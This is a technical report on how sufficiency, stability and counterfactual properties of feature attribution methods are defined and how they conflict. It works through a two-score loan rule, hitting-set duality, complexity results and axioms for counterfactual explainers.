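# Sufficiency, stability and counterfactuals in feature attribution: definitions, conflicts and evidence

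## The three properties and how each is defined

Feature attribution methods are used to explain a single output of a machine-learning model. The model's inputs are called features, and they might be an applicant's income and savings, the pixels of an X-ray, or the words of a film review. From these, the model returns a number or a decision. An attribution method scores each feature's contribution to that output, or selects a few features as the ones that mattered. These methods spread alongside deep neural networks, which have millions of learned parameters that nobody can interpret directly.

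People who rely on these explanations tend to want three things from them. The selected features should be enough on their own to determine the output (sufficiency). Two nearly identical inputs should receive nearly identical explanations (stability). The explanation should also show what would have to be different for the output to change (counterfactuals). Each of these has several exact definitions, and an explanation can satisfy one definition of a property but not another.

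### Attribution methods and a loan rule

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations, represents an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature. Only some methods allow negative numbers. A user who wants a short answer can select the few features with the largest numbers.

The simplest method scores each feature by its gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as that feature alone changes. Gradients of large networks tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's actual value minus its baseline value. These products add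 up to the model's output at the actual input minus its output at the baseline.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. It perturbs the input, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few terms, giving more weight to perturbations close to the input. The simple model's coefficients are the attributions. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's attribution is the average change in output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

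A small loan rule makes the differences visible. A lender has two scores for each applicant, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and approves the loan if either of them reaches 0.5. The model's output is therefore max(x1, x2), the larger of the two, with a cut-off at 0.5. Applicant A has x1 = 0.40 and x2 = 0.39, and the lender denies the loan. Applicant B has 0.60 and 0.58, and gets it. For A, the methods give these attributions:

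| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Linear fit to the same noisy copies, as in LIME but without weights | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.205 | 0.195 |

The gradient attributes everything to x1, because x1 is the larger score and a slight change in x2 doesn't affect the maximum. The Shapley values are almost equal. x1 raises the output from 0 to 0.40 if it is added first and by only 0.01 if it is added second, which averages to 0.205. For x2 the two increases are 0.39 and 0, which average to 0.195. Both methods are correct, but they measure different things about the same denial, so the choice between them has to depend on what the reader of the explanation needs.

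### Sufficiency

Subhash and colleagues describe sufficiency as the absence of false negatives, meaning that the explanation leaves out nothing important. A person who sees only part of what drove a decision can draw wrong conclusions from it. The usual test is to hold the selected features at their present values, change the others, and see whether the decision stays the same. The result depends on how the others are changed. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) sort existing practice into three tests that differ only in how they make this change.

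The fixed-baseline test sets all remaining features to chosen reference values. A set S of features passes if the model's decision on this mixed input matches its decision on the original. For A, holding x1 at 0.40 and setting x2 to 0 leaves the maximum at 0.40, so the lender still denies the loan and x1 passes. The test is easy to run, but its result depends heavily on the baseline. An applicant with two zeros would also be denied, so with this baseline the empty set passes too, even though it explains nothing. If x2 is set to 1 instead, x1 fails. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that some baselines have a natural meaning, such as the placeholder that language models learn during training to treat as a missing word. It is less obvious what value should represent a missing score in a loan application.

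A graded version of the same test, which Subhash and colleagues trace to work on text classifiers, measures how far the output moves, regardless of whether the decision flips. For A with a zero baseline, keeping x1 doesn't change the output, and keeping x2 changes it by 0.01. By this measure, the two features are about equally good explanations.

The probabilistic test draws the remaining features from a distribution instead of setting them to a single baseline. S passes if the decision stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a tolerance the user picks. If we hold A's x1 at 0.40 and draw x2 uniformly between 0 and 1, half the draws fall below 0.5 and keep the denial, and the other half lead to approval. So x1 fails for any δ below 0.5, which includes any tolerance a lender would call strict.

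Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, examine two quantities for this kind of test: the same-decision probability, which was just computed, and the expected prediction, which is the model's average output over the draws. They prefer the expected prediction, partly because an output barely over the cut-off adds as much to the same-decision probability as one of 0.99, and a doctor would care about that difference. The expected prediction also takes far less computation for many pairs of model and distribution, whereas computing the same-decision probability is NP-hard even for very simple probabilistic models, which makes it infeasible at scale in practice.

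The expected prediction and the same-decision probability can diverge. With A's x1 held at 0.40 and x2 uniform, the average output is 0.58, which is above the cut-off for approval, although A was denied. For B, holding x1 at 0.60 guarantees approval, so the same-decision probability is 1, and the average output is 0.68. Wang and colleagues prove that, for an approval, the same-decision probability exceeds (E − T)/(U − T), where E is the expected prediction, T the cut-off and U the highest output still possible. For B this lower bound is 0.18/0.5, or 0.36, which is rather loose given that the actual probability is 1.

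The worst-case test lets the remaining features take any values, and S passes only if no combination of them changes the decision. From here on, "sufficient subset" means a set that passes this test, and it is minimal if dropping any feature would make it fail. Other names in the literature are abductive explanation, sufficient reason and prime implicant explanation. For A, x1 alone fails because x2 could be 1, and x2 alone fails for the same reason, so the only minimal sufficient subset is {x1, x2}. For B, the loan is approved with x1 at 0.60 whatever the value of x2, and the same holds for x2 at 0.58, so B has two minimal sufficient subsets, {x1} and {x2}.

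A minimal sufficient subset need not be the smallest one. If a lender approved anyone with a high x1, and also anyone with both x2 and x3 high, then an applicant with high values for all three would have two minimal sufficient subsets, {x1} and {x2, x3}. Some researchers, including Bassan and colleagues, look for the smallest sufficient subset.

Many researchers weaken the worst-case test by letting the remaining features vary only within a distance ε of their present values. The result then depends on ε. For A, with ε below 0.10, no permitted change produces an approval, so the empty set counts as sufficient. Between 0.10 and 0.11, raising x1 can reach the cut-off but raising x2 cannot, so x1 alone is sufficient. From 0.11 upwards, a sufficient set must include both features again. The claim "x1 is sufficient for this denial" can be right or wrong under each of the three tests, depending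 on which version of the test is used.

The case for the strict version is clearest when people act on an explanation. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives the example of a bank that grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal three tenths of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 therefore has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that their income and deposit suffice, which is true as long as nobody interferes with the savings. Relying on this, the applicant spends 20,000 of the savings and loses the loan. Savings of 45,001 would secure the loan at any income, so telling the applicant that could not mislead them in the same way. Beckers calls the first relation weak sufficiency and the second, which corresponds to the worst-case test, direct sufficiency.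 He proposes an intermediate definition that lets an explanation depend on some variables being left alone, provided it lists them.

Worst-case explanations often have to include many features to rule out every exception, as Wang and colleagues note, and some of those exceptions may be inputs that never occur. All these tests also hold some features fixed and replace others, which produces mixtures that may never have appeared in training. The model's behaviour on these mixtures may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real cases. Bassan and colleagues treat this as one of the two main weaknesses of methods that search for sufficient subsets after training.

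"Sufficiency" also has another meaning. For example, *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word for how reliably two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. This property concerns pairs of inputs, and measuring it does not involve holding any features fixed.

### Stability

Stability concerns whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Subhash and colleagues point out that a user who has read the explanation for one case tends to assume that it applies to cases that look the same, and may act wrongly if it does not. Unstable explanations can also be manipulated. For example, an invisible change to a medical scan could leave the diagnosis unchanged but shift the highlighted region away from a tumour.

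*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two more reasons for wanting stability. The first is that an explanation meant to be valid around a point should stay roughly constant around that point. The second is that anyone using the explanation as a simple stand-in for the model, to predict its output on neighbouring inputs, needs the explanation to hold for those inputs.

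Their measure is a local version of what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. Write Φ(x) for the explanation of input x. For every other input x′ within a small distance ε of x, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The local Lipschitz ratio at x is the largest value this fraction takes, or approaches, in the neighbourhood. The restriction to a neighbourhood matters because explanations of very different inputs need not resemble each other. Where features are categorical and small changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare x only with nearby examples from the data. They set no target value for the ratio and use it to rank methods.

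*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation, ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖, over all x′ within a radius r of x, without dividing by the distance between inputs. This is at most r times the local Lipschitz ratio over the same neighbourhood, so a bound on the ratio also bounds the sensitivity. A bound on the sensitivity does not bound the ratio, because an explanation can change abruptly between very close inputs while the total change stays within the bound. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity because random sampling estimates it well.

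Applicant A shows how the two measures behave. The gradient is (1, 0) at A and (0, 1) for any applicant whose x2 exceeds x1. The nearest such applicants are just over 0.007 away. Within a radius of 0.01, the maximum sensitivity is therefore the distance between the two gradients, √2 or about 1.41, and the Lipschitz ratio approaches 1.41 divided by 0.007, or about 200. At a radius of 0.005, both measures are zero. The model's output hardly changes within the larger radius, and every applicant there is denied.

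Subhash and colleagues record a variant that takes the mean change over the neighbourhood instead of the maximum, so that a few odd points do not determine the result. Only about 9 per cent of the disc of radius 0.01 around A lies on the far side of the line where x1 equals x2, so the average sensitivity of the gradient there is about 0.13, which is lower than the maximum. Other variants in their survey measure the change as a percentage, to allow comparison between methods whose attributions have different sizes, or measure the distance between inputs by the network's internal activations.

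SmoothGrad is much more stable at A. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, its attributions shift gradually from one feature to the other, and the Lipschitz ratio is about 5.6, compared with 200 for the plain gradient. More generally, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a continuous variant of LIME both have a finite Lipschitz constant everywhere. The constant grows with the model's steepest gradient, shrinks as the noise widens, and does not depend on the number of features.

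A low value may not always be desirable. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits on one feature at its root. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches and may then face entirely different checks, so accurate explanations of them have to differ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the desired stability depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model wants an exact trace from output to input, including any quirks. Someone who wants to learn about the underlying subject matter is better served by the aspects the model uses consistently across a neighbourhood, so for that reader the explanation should perhaps be more stable than the model. Subhash and colleagues similarly recommend seeking as much stability as faithfulness permits. A fixed cap on the ratio would also suppress changes in the explanation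 where the model's decision changes.

Two other properties have similar names. Stability across retrained models keeps the input fixed and varies the model. Suppose the lender refits the rule and gets max(x1, x2 + 0.03). A and B get the same decisions as before, but the gradient for both switches from x1 to x2. A customer who asked before and after the refit would get different explanations for the same decision, and would have reason to complain. Explanations should still depend on the model to some extent. Subhash and colleagues describe a well-known check that replaces the trained weights with random ones, and an explanation that stays the same fails it. The second property is stability under added features, which Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) define for selections in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. It requires that the decision made from the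 selected features alone stay the same when further features are revealed, which is closer to sufficiency. In this report, "stability" on its own refers to small changes in the input.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactuals are more useful than the first two properties to applicant A, who wants the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that explanations should help a person affected by an automated decision to understand it, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what could change to bring a better result in future. They argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. Their example explanation is for someone who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000.

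In their definition, a counterfactual explanation lists some variables and their present values, and then other values for those same variables under which the model would have returned a different result, with everything else held constant. Many such lists exist for any decision. The ideal one changes as little as possible, so the authors turn the search into an optimisation. For an original input x and a desired output y′, they look for the changed input x′ that solves

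min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, d measures the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets the weight on reaching the target. In practice, one repeatedly solves for x′ and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

For A, with y′ = 0.5 and distance measured as the plain sum of changes, x′ stays at A while λ is 5 or less, because no move lowers the objective. The best x′ has x1 at 0.45 when λ = 10, 0.49 when λ = 50 and 0.499 when λ = 500. The solution approaches (0.50, 0.39), so A gets the loan if x1 rises by 0.10. Because each round stops slightly short of that point, anyone using the method with a hard cut-off has to aim slightly past it or check the final decision.

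Which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance function. Raising x2 by 0.11 would also get A the loan, and x1 is the nearer option only because distance here is the plain sum of changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies among people, before adding the changes up. If x2 varied twice as much as x1 in the lender's data, the nearest counterfactual would be the rise in x2. They also prefer a sum of absolute changes to a sum of squares, because squares favour many tiny changes spread over all features, and people find explanations that change only one or two features easier to follow.

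Their own trial on law-school data shows the effect of a poor choice of distance measure. They searched for changes that would bring a student's predicted first-year grade to the average, starting from a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. Using squared distance on the raw numbers, with race restricted to its two permitted codes, the search produced a grade average of 8.4. When they rescaled each feature by its spread, it produced a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. Before they restricted the race variable, the search had also assigned it fractions and negative numbers. Building inputs to fool image classifiers involves nearly the same optimisation, and they take this as a warning that an input must be possible as well as close.

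Counterfactuals can also be defined by subsets of features, without using distance. This version identifies which features to change but, unlike the optimisation, not by how much. A contrastive subset is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision while the others stay fixed. A has two, {x1} and {x2}, because raising either score to 0.5 brings approval. B has one, {x1, x2}, because a denial requires both scores to fall below 0.5.

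A single counterfactual gives limited information, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. The one nearest to A changes only x1, but that does not mean x2 had no bearing on the decision. They make the same point about race. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that it doesn't. The person may also be unable to make the nearest change. To address these limits, they propose offering several different counterfactuals.

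Recourse is the narrower term for a change within a person's reach that gets them the decision they want, so differences between the model and the world matter here. In Beckers's example, people with large savings tend to rent a safety deposit box, and a model might learn to approve everyone who has one. Renting a box would then be a valid counterfactual for the model but bad financial advice. The difference can also help the applicant. Under the bank's formula, someone 10,000 short of the bar needs 10,000 more in income if their savings don't change. But in that example savings rise with income, so each extra pound of income adds two and a half to the total, and a little over 4,000 is enough. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave causal structure out of their definition, which makes counterfactuals easy to compute but leaves whoever gives the advice to work out how changing one feature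 would affect the others.

### How many definitions there are

Subhash and colleagues found that papers use different names for the same property and the same name for different properties. Robustness in one paper is called stability in another, and occasionally fidelity. They sort almost all the formulas they collected into four groups: robustness, faithfulness, complexity (roughly, how long or demanding an explanation is) and homogeneity (whether quality is even across groups of people). In this scheme, sufficiency falls under faithfulness as one way to test it.

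The fullest count of metrics for explanation quality is in *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed such a metric or a variant of one. It merged the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly measure fidelity, the review's term for faithfulness. One group, which perturbs features in order of their supposed importance and measures the change in output, draws on 75 of the papers. An earlier review that it lists had counted 66 metrics for counterfactuals alone. Few of the metrics come with a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones, so a paper can report an improvement on its chosen metric without showing that its explanations are good enough to use.

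### Easy alone, hard together

A high score on a single property also means little because each of the three is trivial to achieve. Bassan and colleagues note that the set of all features is always sufficient, for any model and any input, because nothing is left to vary. This set is also stable under added features in the sense of Xue and colleagues, because there are none to add. An explanation that never changes has a Lipschitz ratio and a maximum sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues prove that no explanation can have lower sensitivity, and they call this constant explanation vacuous. The nearest counterfactual, if one exists, always shows a change that alters the model's decision, because the search accepts only inputs on which the model gives the other decision.

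Requiring a sufficient subset to be small rules out the trivial answer of keeping every feature, but it makes the subset hard to compute. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset for a standard neural network is NP-complete under the fixed-baseline test. Under the worst-case test, the problem is complete for a class believed to be harder still, because even checking one candidate subset is difficult. Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general. In the worst-case version, guaranteeing a subset whose size is within a factor of somewhat less than the square root of the number of features from the smallest is just as hard. These results concern guarantees on every possible input. Practical methods can still do well on many inputs, but they cannot guarantee that no shorter subset exists.

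The properties still conflict with only two features, where computation is no obstacle. If a lender's short explanation to A names only x1, as the gradient does, it identifies the smallest change that would get A approved. But x1 alone is not sufficient, and the explanation switches to x2 for a nearly identical applicant. Naming both scores is sufficient, and stable if the lender does it for everyone, but it doesn't show A that raising one score by 0.10 would be enough. Naming x1 for every applicant is short and perfectly stable, and it serves A tolerably, but an applicant with scores of 0.30 and 0.45 would think they need another 0.20 on x1, when 0.05 on x2 is enough. The property that conflicts with stability here is what theorists call recourse sensitivity, the requirement that an attribution always point to a change that works.

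Either score alone fully explains B's approval, but neither shows what would reverse it, since both would have to fall. A's denial takes both scores to explain, although changing one is enough to overturn it. This pattern reflects a general relation that logicians call hitting-set duality, through which minimal sufficient subsets and contrastive subsets determine each other under the worst-case definitions.

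## Proofs linking sufficient subsets to counterfactual changes

Minimal sufficient subsets and contrastive subsets swap places between A's denial and B's approval. The link between them lies in their definitions, which differ in whether they require something of all inputs or of at least one. Write x for the actual input and f for the model's decision. Then:

- A set S is sufficient if, for all inputs z that match x on S, f(z) = f(x).
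- A set C can change the decision if there exists an input z that matches x on every feature outside C and has f(z) ≠ f(x).

Minimal sufficient subsets and contrastive subsets are the sets of each kind from which no feature can be dropped.

Suppose S is not sufficient. Then some input matches x on S but gets a different decision, so changing only features outside S can change the decision. The reasoning also works in reverse, so a set is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside it cannot change the decision.

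### Hitting-set duality

A set "hits" another set if they share at least one member. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal sufficient subsets for a decision are exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive subset. They also proved that the contrastive subsets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal sufficient subset.

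A sufficient subset must hit every contrastive subset. If it missed one, changing the features in that subset would alter the decision while the supposedly sufficient features stayed the same. Conversely, a set that hits every contrastive subset must be sufficient. If it weren't, changing the features outside it could alter the decision, so those features would include a contrastive subset that the set missed. The proof of the theorem's other half is the same, with sufficient and contrastive subsets swapped.

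A's contrastive subsets are {x1} and {x2}, so a set must contain both scores to hit them both. B's only contrastive subset is {x1, x2}, so either score is enough to hit it. The theorem also shows that a feature belongs to every sufficient subset exactly when changing it alone can alter the decision. Raising x1 alone would get A the loan, so every sufficient explanation of A's denial includes x1.

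Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. They treat each of the input's feature values as a statement and add the false statement that the model decides differently, which produces a contradiction. A minimal group of feature values that preserves the contradiction is a minimal sufficient subset, and a minimal group whose removal ends it is a contrastive subset. Logicians already had algorithms for listing both kinds of group, so the theorem also provided a way to compute the explanations.

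The duality covers only the question of why the model didn't decide something else, whatever that might be. If the lender could also refer applications to a human underwriter, a sufficient subset for A's denial would have to rule out both approval and referral, so a list of the changes that lead to approval wouldn't be enough to reconstruct it. The proof also requires the worst-case test, because under the fixed-baseline and probabilistic tests, a larger set can fail where a smaller one passes.

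### Complete lists and short answers

Anyone who has the complete list of sufficient subsets can work out the complete list of contrastive subsets, and vice versa, so either list can answer both "why this decision?" and "what would change it?" But people usually get one short answer, and the features in it tend to differ depending on which question it answers.

Suppose a lender has two income checks and two savings checks, and approves anyone who passes both checks of either kind. If an applicant passes all four, either pair is sufficient for the approval. To reverse it, one income check and one savings check would have to fail. The smallest sufficient subsets and the smallest contrastive subsets all have two features, but no pair is both sufficient and contrastive. A method that reports the top two features can give only one kind of subset. If it reports three, they include both kinds, but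 the reader can't tell which two features form which subset.

Models that add up weighted features and apply a cut-off are an exception, because a single ranking of the features gives both a smallest sufficient subset and a smallest contrastive subset. Features are ranked by the most that changing each one could move the total towards the other decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use such a ranking to find the smallest sufficient subset for a perceptron, the simplest neural network. They hold the top features fixed, adding one at a time until changing all the others could not bring the total to the cut-off. Changing the top features instead, until the total reaches the cut-off, gives a smallest contrastive subset. The two subsets may differ in size. The ranking depends on how far each feature can move as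 well as on its weight, so it may differ from a ranking by gradient.

Real models often have many explanations of each kind. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for ensembles of small decision trees trained on six public datasets. The average number of minimal sufficient subsets per input ranged from about 2 to 59 across the datasets, and the average number of contrastive subsets from about 2 to 67. The contrastive subsets tended to be smaller, and many had only one feature. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may prefer them for this reason but did not test this with users.

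A single decision tree can have far more minimal sufficient subsets than contrastive ones for the same case. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, found that the median case in one set of lending data had about 459 trillion minimal sufficient subsets but only 157 contrastive ones. One image of a handwritten digit had 482 billion minimal sufficient subsets, some of them very different from each other, so showing a user one of these as the reason for the decision would be arbitrary. Audemard and colleagues propose reporting the share of minimal sufficient subsets that contain each feature. For A this share is 1 for both scores, and for B it is one half.

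Attribution scores only partly match the contrastive subsets. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels that appear in the 100 smallest contrastive subsets, about 60 of the 784 pixels on average. They then took the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP scores and found that 40 per cent were in this group, compared with about 8 per cent expected by chance. Many of the pixels that could flip a decision on their own were at the edge of the image, where the generator tends to leave grey specks. The contrastive subsets thus showed that the classifier relied on a flaw in the training data, which was hard to see from the SHAP scores alone.

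### Counterfactuals that cover a region

A contrastive subset doesn't specify new values for its features. For example, {x1} is contrastive for A, but raising x1 to 0.45 doesn't change the decision. The nearest counterfactual gives a value, but it guarantees the new decision only for that exact input. If something else about the applicant changes in the meantime, the model might decide differently again.

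In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) address both problems with what they call conjunctive counterfactuals. Each lists features to change, their new values, and a "support" of features that must keep their present values. All other features can take any value. The definition combines the two quantifiers: there exist new values and a support such that, for all inputs that have both, the decision differs from the original.

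In their example, the model takes three yes-or-no features and returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 is 1. In loan terms, the lender approves anyone who has both a job and a deposit, or who has a guarantor. An applicant with only a job, (1, 0, 0), is denied. The one minimal sufficient subset is {x2, x3}, so the contrastive subsets are {x2} and {x3}. Changing either feature reverses the denial, but the conjunctive counterfactuals differ in what else must stay fixed. Adding a deposit brings approval only if the applicant keeps the job, with or without a guarantor. Adding a guarantor brings approval whatever happens to the job and the deposit. In the original loan rule, A's counterfactual needs no support either, because an x1 of 0.50 brings approval at any x2.

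Computing a conjunctive counterfactual takes two steps. A program first finds a contrastive subset and a changed input that gets the other decision. It then finds a minimal sufficient subset for the new decision on the changed input. The sufficient subset must include every changed feature, because otherwise a smaller change would have been enough and the contrastive subset would not be minimal. Its other features form the support, which lists what to leave unchanged. The minimal sets of features to change are therefore the contrastive subsets, and the counterfactual adds their new values and the support. Beckers wants explanations to include this kind of list.

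The researchers tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets. It always finished, with a median time of half a second for tree ensembles and less than a tenth of a second for small neural networks, and it changed about two features on average. They also tried listing every changed input that differs from the original in the fewest features, which is closer to the standard philosophical account of counterfactuals. On the tree ensembles, this alternative reached a five-minute limit in 428 cases.

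The scope of the guarantee depends on the model. On average, 58 per cent of features were free for tree ensembles and 17 per cent for neural networks. In 22 per cent of the neural network cases, no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only the changed input itself. Choosing a changed input further from the decision boundary raised the networks' average to 22 per cent and reduced the share of cases with no free features to 12 per cent. The networks had at most 1,121 parameters, so the timings cannot be extrapolated to the much larger networks that process images or text.

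The guarantee rarely required extra changes. The new method changed no more features than DiCE, a popular generator of counterfactual inputs, in 87 per cent of the tree-ensemble cases and 80 per cent of the network cases. An implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method changed about 20 features on average, but it minimises total distance rather than the number of features changed, so its count isn't directly comparable. Computing a minimal sufficient subset for each input that DiCE returned was a more informative test. For 23 per cent of these inputs on tree ensembles and 9 per cent on networks, the subset left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so a person following DiCE's advice would have made a change they didn't need.

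### Which requirements a counterfactual explainer can meet together

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) state nine requirements for counterfactual explanations as axioms and determine which can hold together. They define an explanation as a set of feature values and assume each feature has finitely many possible values. An explainer may return several explanations for one input, or none.

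| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation lists only values that the input has |
| Coreness | An explanation lists only values shared by all inputs with the same decision |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly the listed values with any others changes the decision |
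| Novelty | An explanation lists only values that the input does not have |
| Strong Validity | Every input with the listed values gets a different decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting the listed values into this input changes its decision |

They prove that no explainer can satisfy all of the axioms in any of these seven sets on every model and input:

- Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
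- Success, Novelty and Strong Validity
- Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Success appears in every set because an explainer that never returned anything would trivially satisfy the other eight axioms. The theorem therefore describes what an explainer must give up to always return an answer.

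Feasibility rules out Weak Validity for any model, because an explanation that lists only values the input already has changes nothing when those values are put into the input. Other conflicts depend on the model. For example, a fraud check might flag an application when exactly one of two records shows a foreign address. If both addresses are domestic, the application is not flagged. Changing one address to foreign triggers the flag only if the other stays domestic, so no set of new values guarantees a flag. No explanation of this application can therefore satisfy both Novelty and Strong Validity. A conjunctive counterfactual avoids the problem by listing the unchanged domestic address as support, but this violates Novelty.

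Equivalence is a very strict property related to stability, and the loan rule shows why it causes a problem. A high x1 is enough for approval whatever x2 is, and a high x2 is enough whatever x1 is, so every possible value of each score belongs to some approved applicant. If an explanation must be the same for all approved applicants and list only values that none of them has, it must be empty.

The axioms divide counterfactual explanations into five types. Two of them, which Amgoud and Cooper call necessary reasons, describe what the decision depends on ("if it had not been hot, the choice would not have been the beach"). The other three, which they call sufficient reasons, describe values that would lead to a different decision ("if it had been freezing"). "Sufficient" here means sufficient for a different decision, not for the present one. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing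 methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, produce the type that satisfies Novelty and Weak Validity. An explanation of this type always exists, but it guarantees a different decision only when the rest of the input stays the same.

Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better because they are shorter. In their example of choosing an outing by the weather, one necessary reason, the heat, takes the place of eight sufficient ones. But necessary reasons often don't exist, especially for numerical features. A has none, because A is still denied when x1 moves from 0.40 to 0.41, with or without a similar change in x2. Amgoud and Cooper also criticise contrastive subsets for showing only that some change would alter the decision, and consider them useless to a person when features have more than two values. A conjunctive counterfactual avoids this criticism because it specifies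 the new values.

### The cost of computing explanations

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in the class NP, a computer can at least check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. For problems in the class coNP, a computer can check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time.

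Under the worst-case test, finding a neural network's smallest sufficient subset means asking whether there exists a subset such that the decision holds for all completions. Questions of this form make up Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset of a multilayer network is complete for this class. The fixed-baseline version is only NP-complete because one run of the model is enough to check a subset.

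| Model | Smallest sufficient subset | Smallest contrastive subset |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Additive model, neural-network components, continuous features | coNP-hard | NP-complete |
| Multilayer neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard |

Decision trees show why the columns differ. To change the decision, an input has to reach a leaf with the other label. For each such leaf, a program can list the features that would have to change for the input to reach it, then discard any list that contains another. The remaining lists are all the contrastive subsets, and there are at most as many of them as there are leaves. A smallest sufficient subset is a smallest set that contains at least one feature from each contrastive subset, and finding one is NP-hard.

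Finding a sufficient subset of a decision tree's features is easy again if the subset only has to be minimal, not the smallest possible. The features on the path that the input follows are sufficient, but arbitrarily many of them may be unnecessary. A program can check them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest are still sufficient without it. On the 12 datasets for which Audemard and colleagues report details, the median size of the resulting subsets matched the median size of the smallest sufficient subsets on 11 and was one feature larger on the other.

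*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that explanations can be hard to compute even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, which have a reputation for being easy to interpret. If each feature has a small fixed set of values, a program can try them all to find how far each feature could move the total. It can then find the smallest sufficient subset, and the smallest subset whose change could alter the prediction, in polynomial time. This is also possible with continuous features if the functions are the usual smooth curves, but not if each function is a neural network or an ensemble of trees.

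These results concern the worst case. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that NP-hard problems need not be intractable in practice, since modern logic solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. The timings for conjunctive counterfactuals support this for tree ensembles and very small networks. For larger networks, one alternative is to train the network to output a sufficient subset along with its prediction.

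The probabilistic test allows some exceptions, but it makes the computation harder. Under the worst-case test, adding a feature to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient. The probabilistic test lacks this property, known as monotonicity. For example, an applicant with x1 = 0.60 and x2 = 0.30 gets the loan. If we draw both scores uniformly, the chance of approval is 0.75. If we hold x2 at 0.30 and draw only x1, it falls to 0.50. With a required probability of 0.7, the empty set passes and {x2} fails.

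Without monotonicity, a program that drops features one at a time can stop at a larger set than necessary. In the fraud check, suppose that one record in ten shows a foreign address, independently of the other record, and that an application with two foreign addresses is not flagged. Holding both addresses fixed always preserves this decision. Holding only one preserves it with probability 0.1, because the other record would have to be foreign too. But if neither is fixed, two random records agree with probability 0.82. If the required probability is 0.8, a program that starts from both features can't drop either one, even though the empty set would be sufficient.

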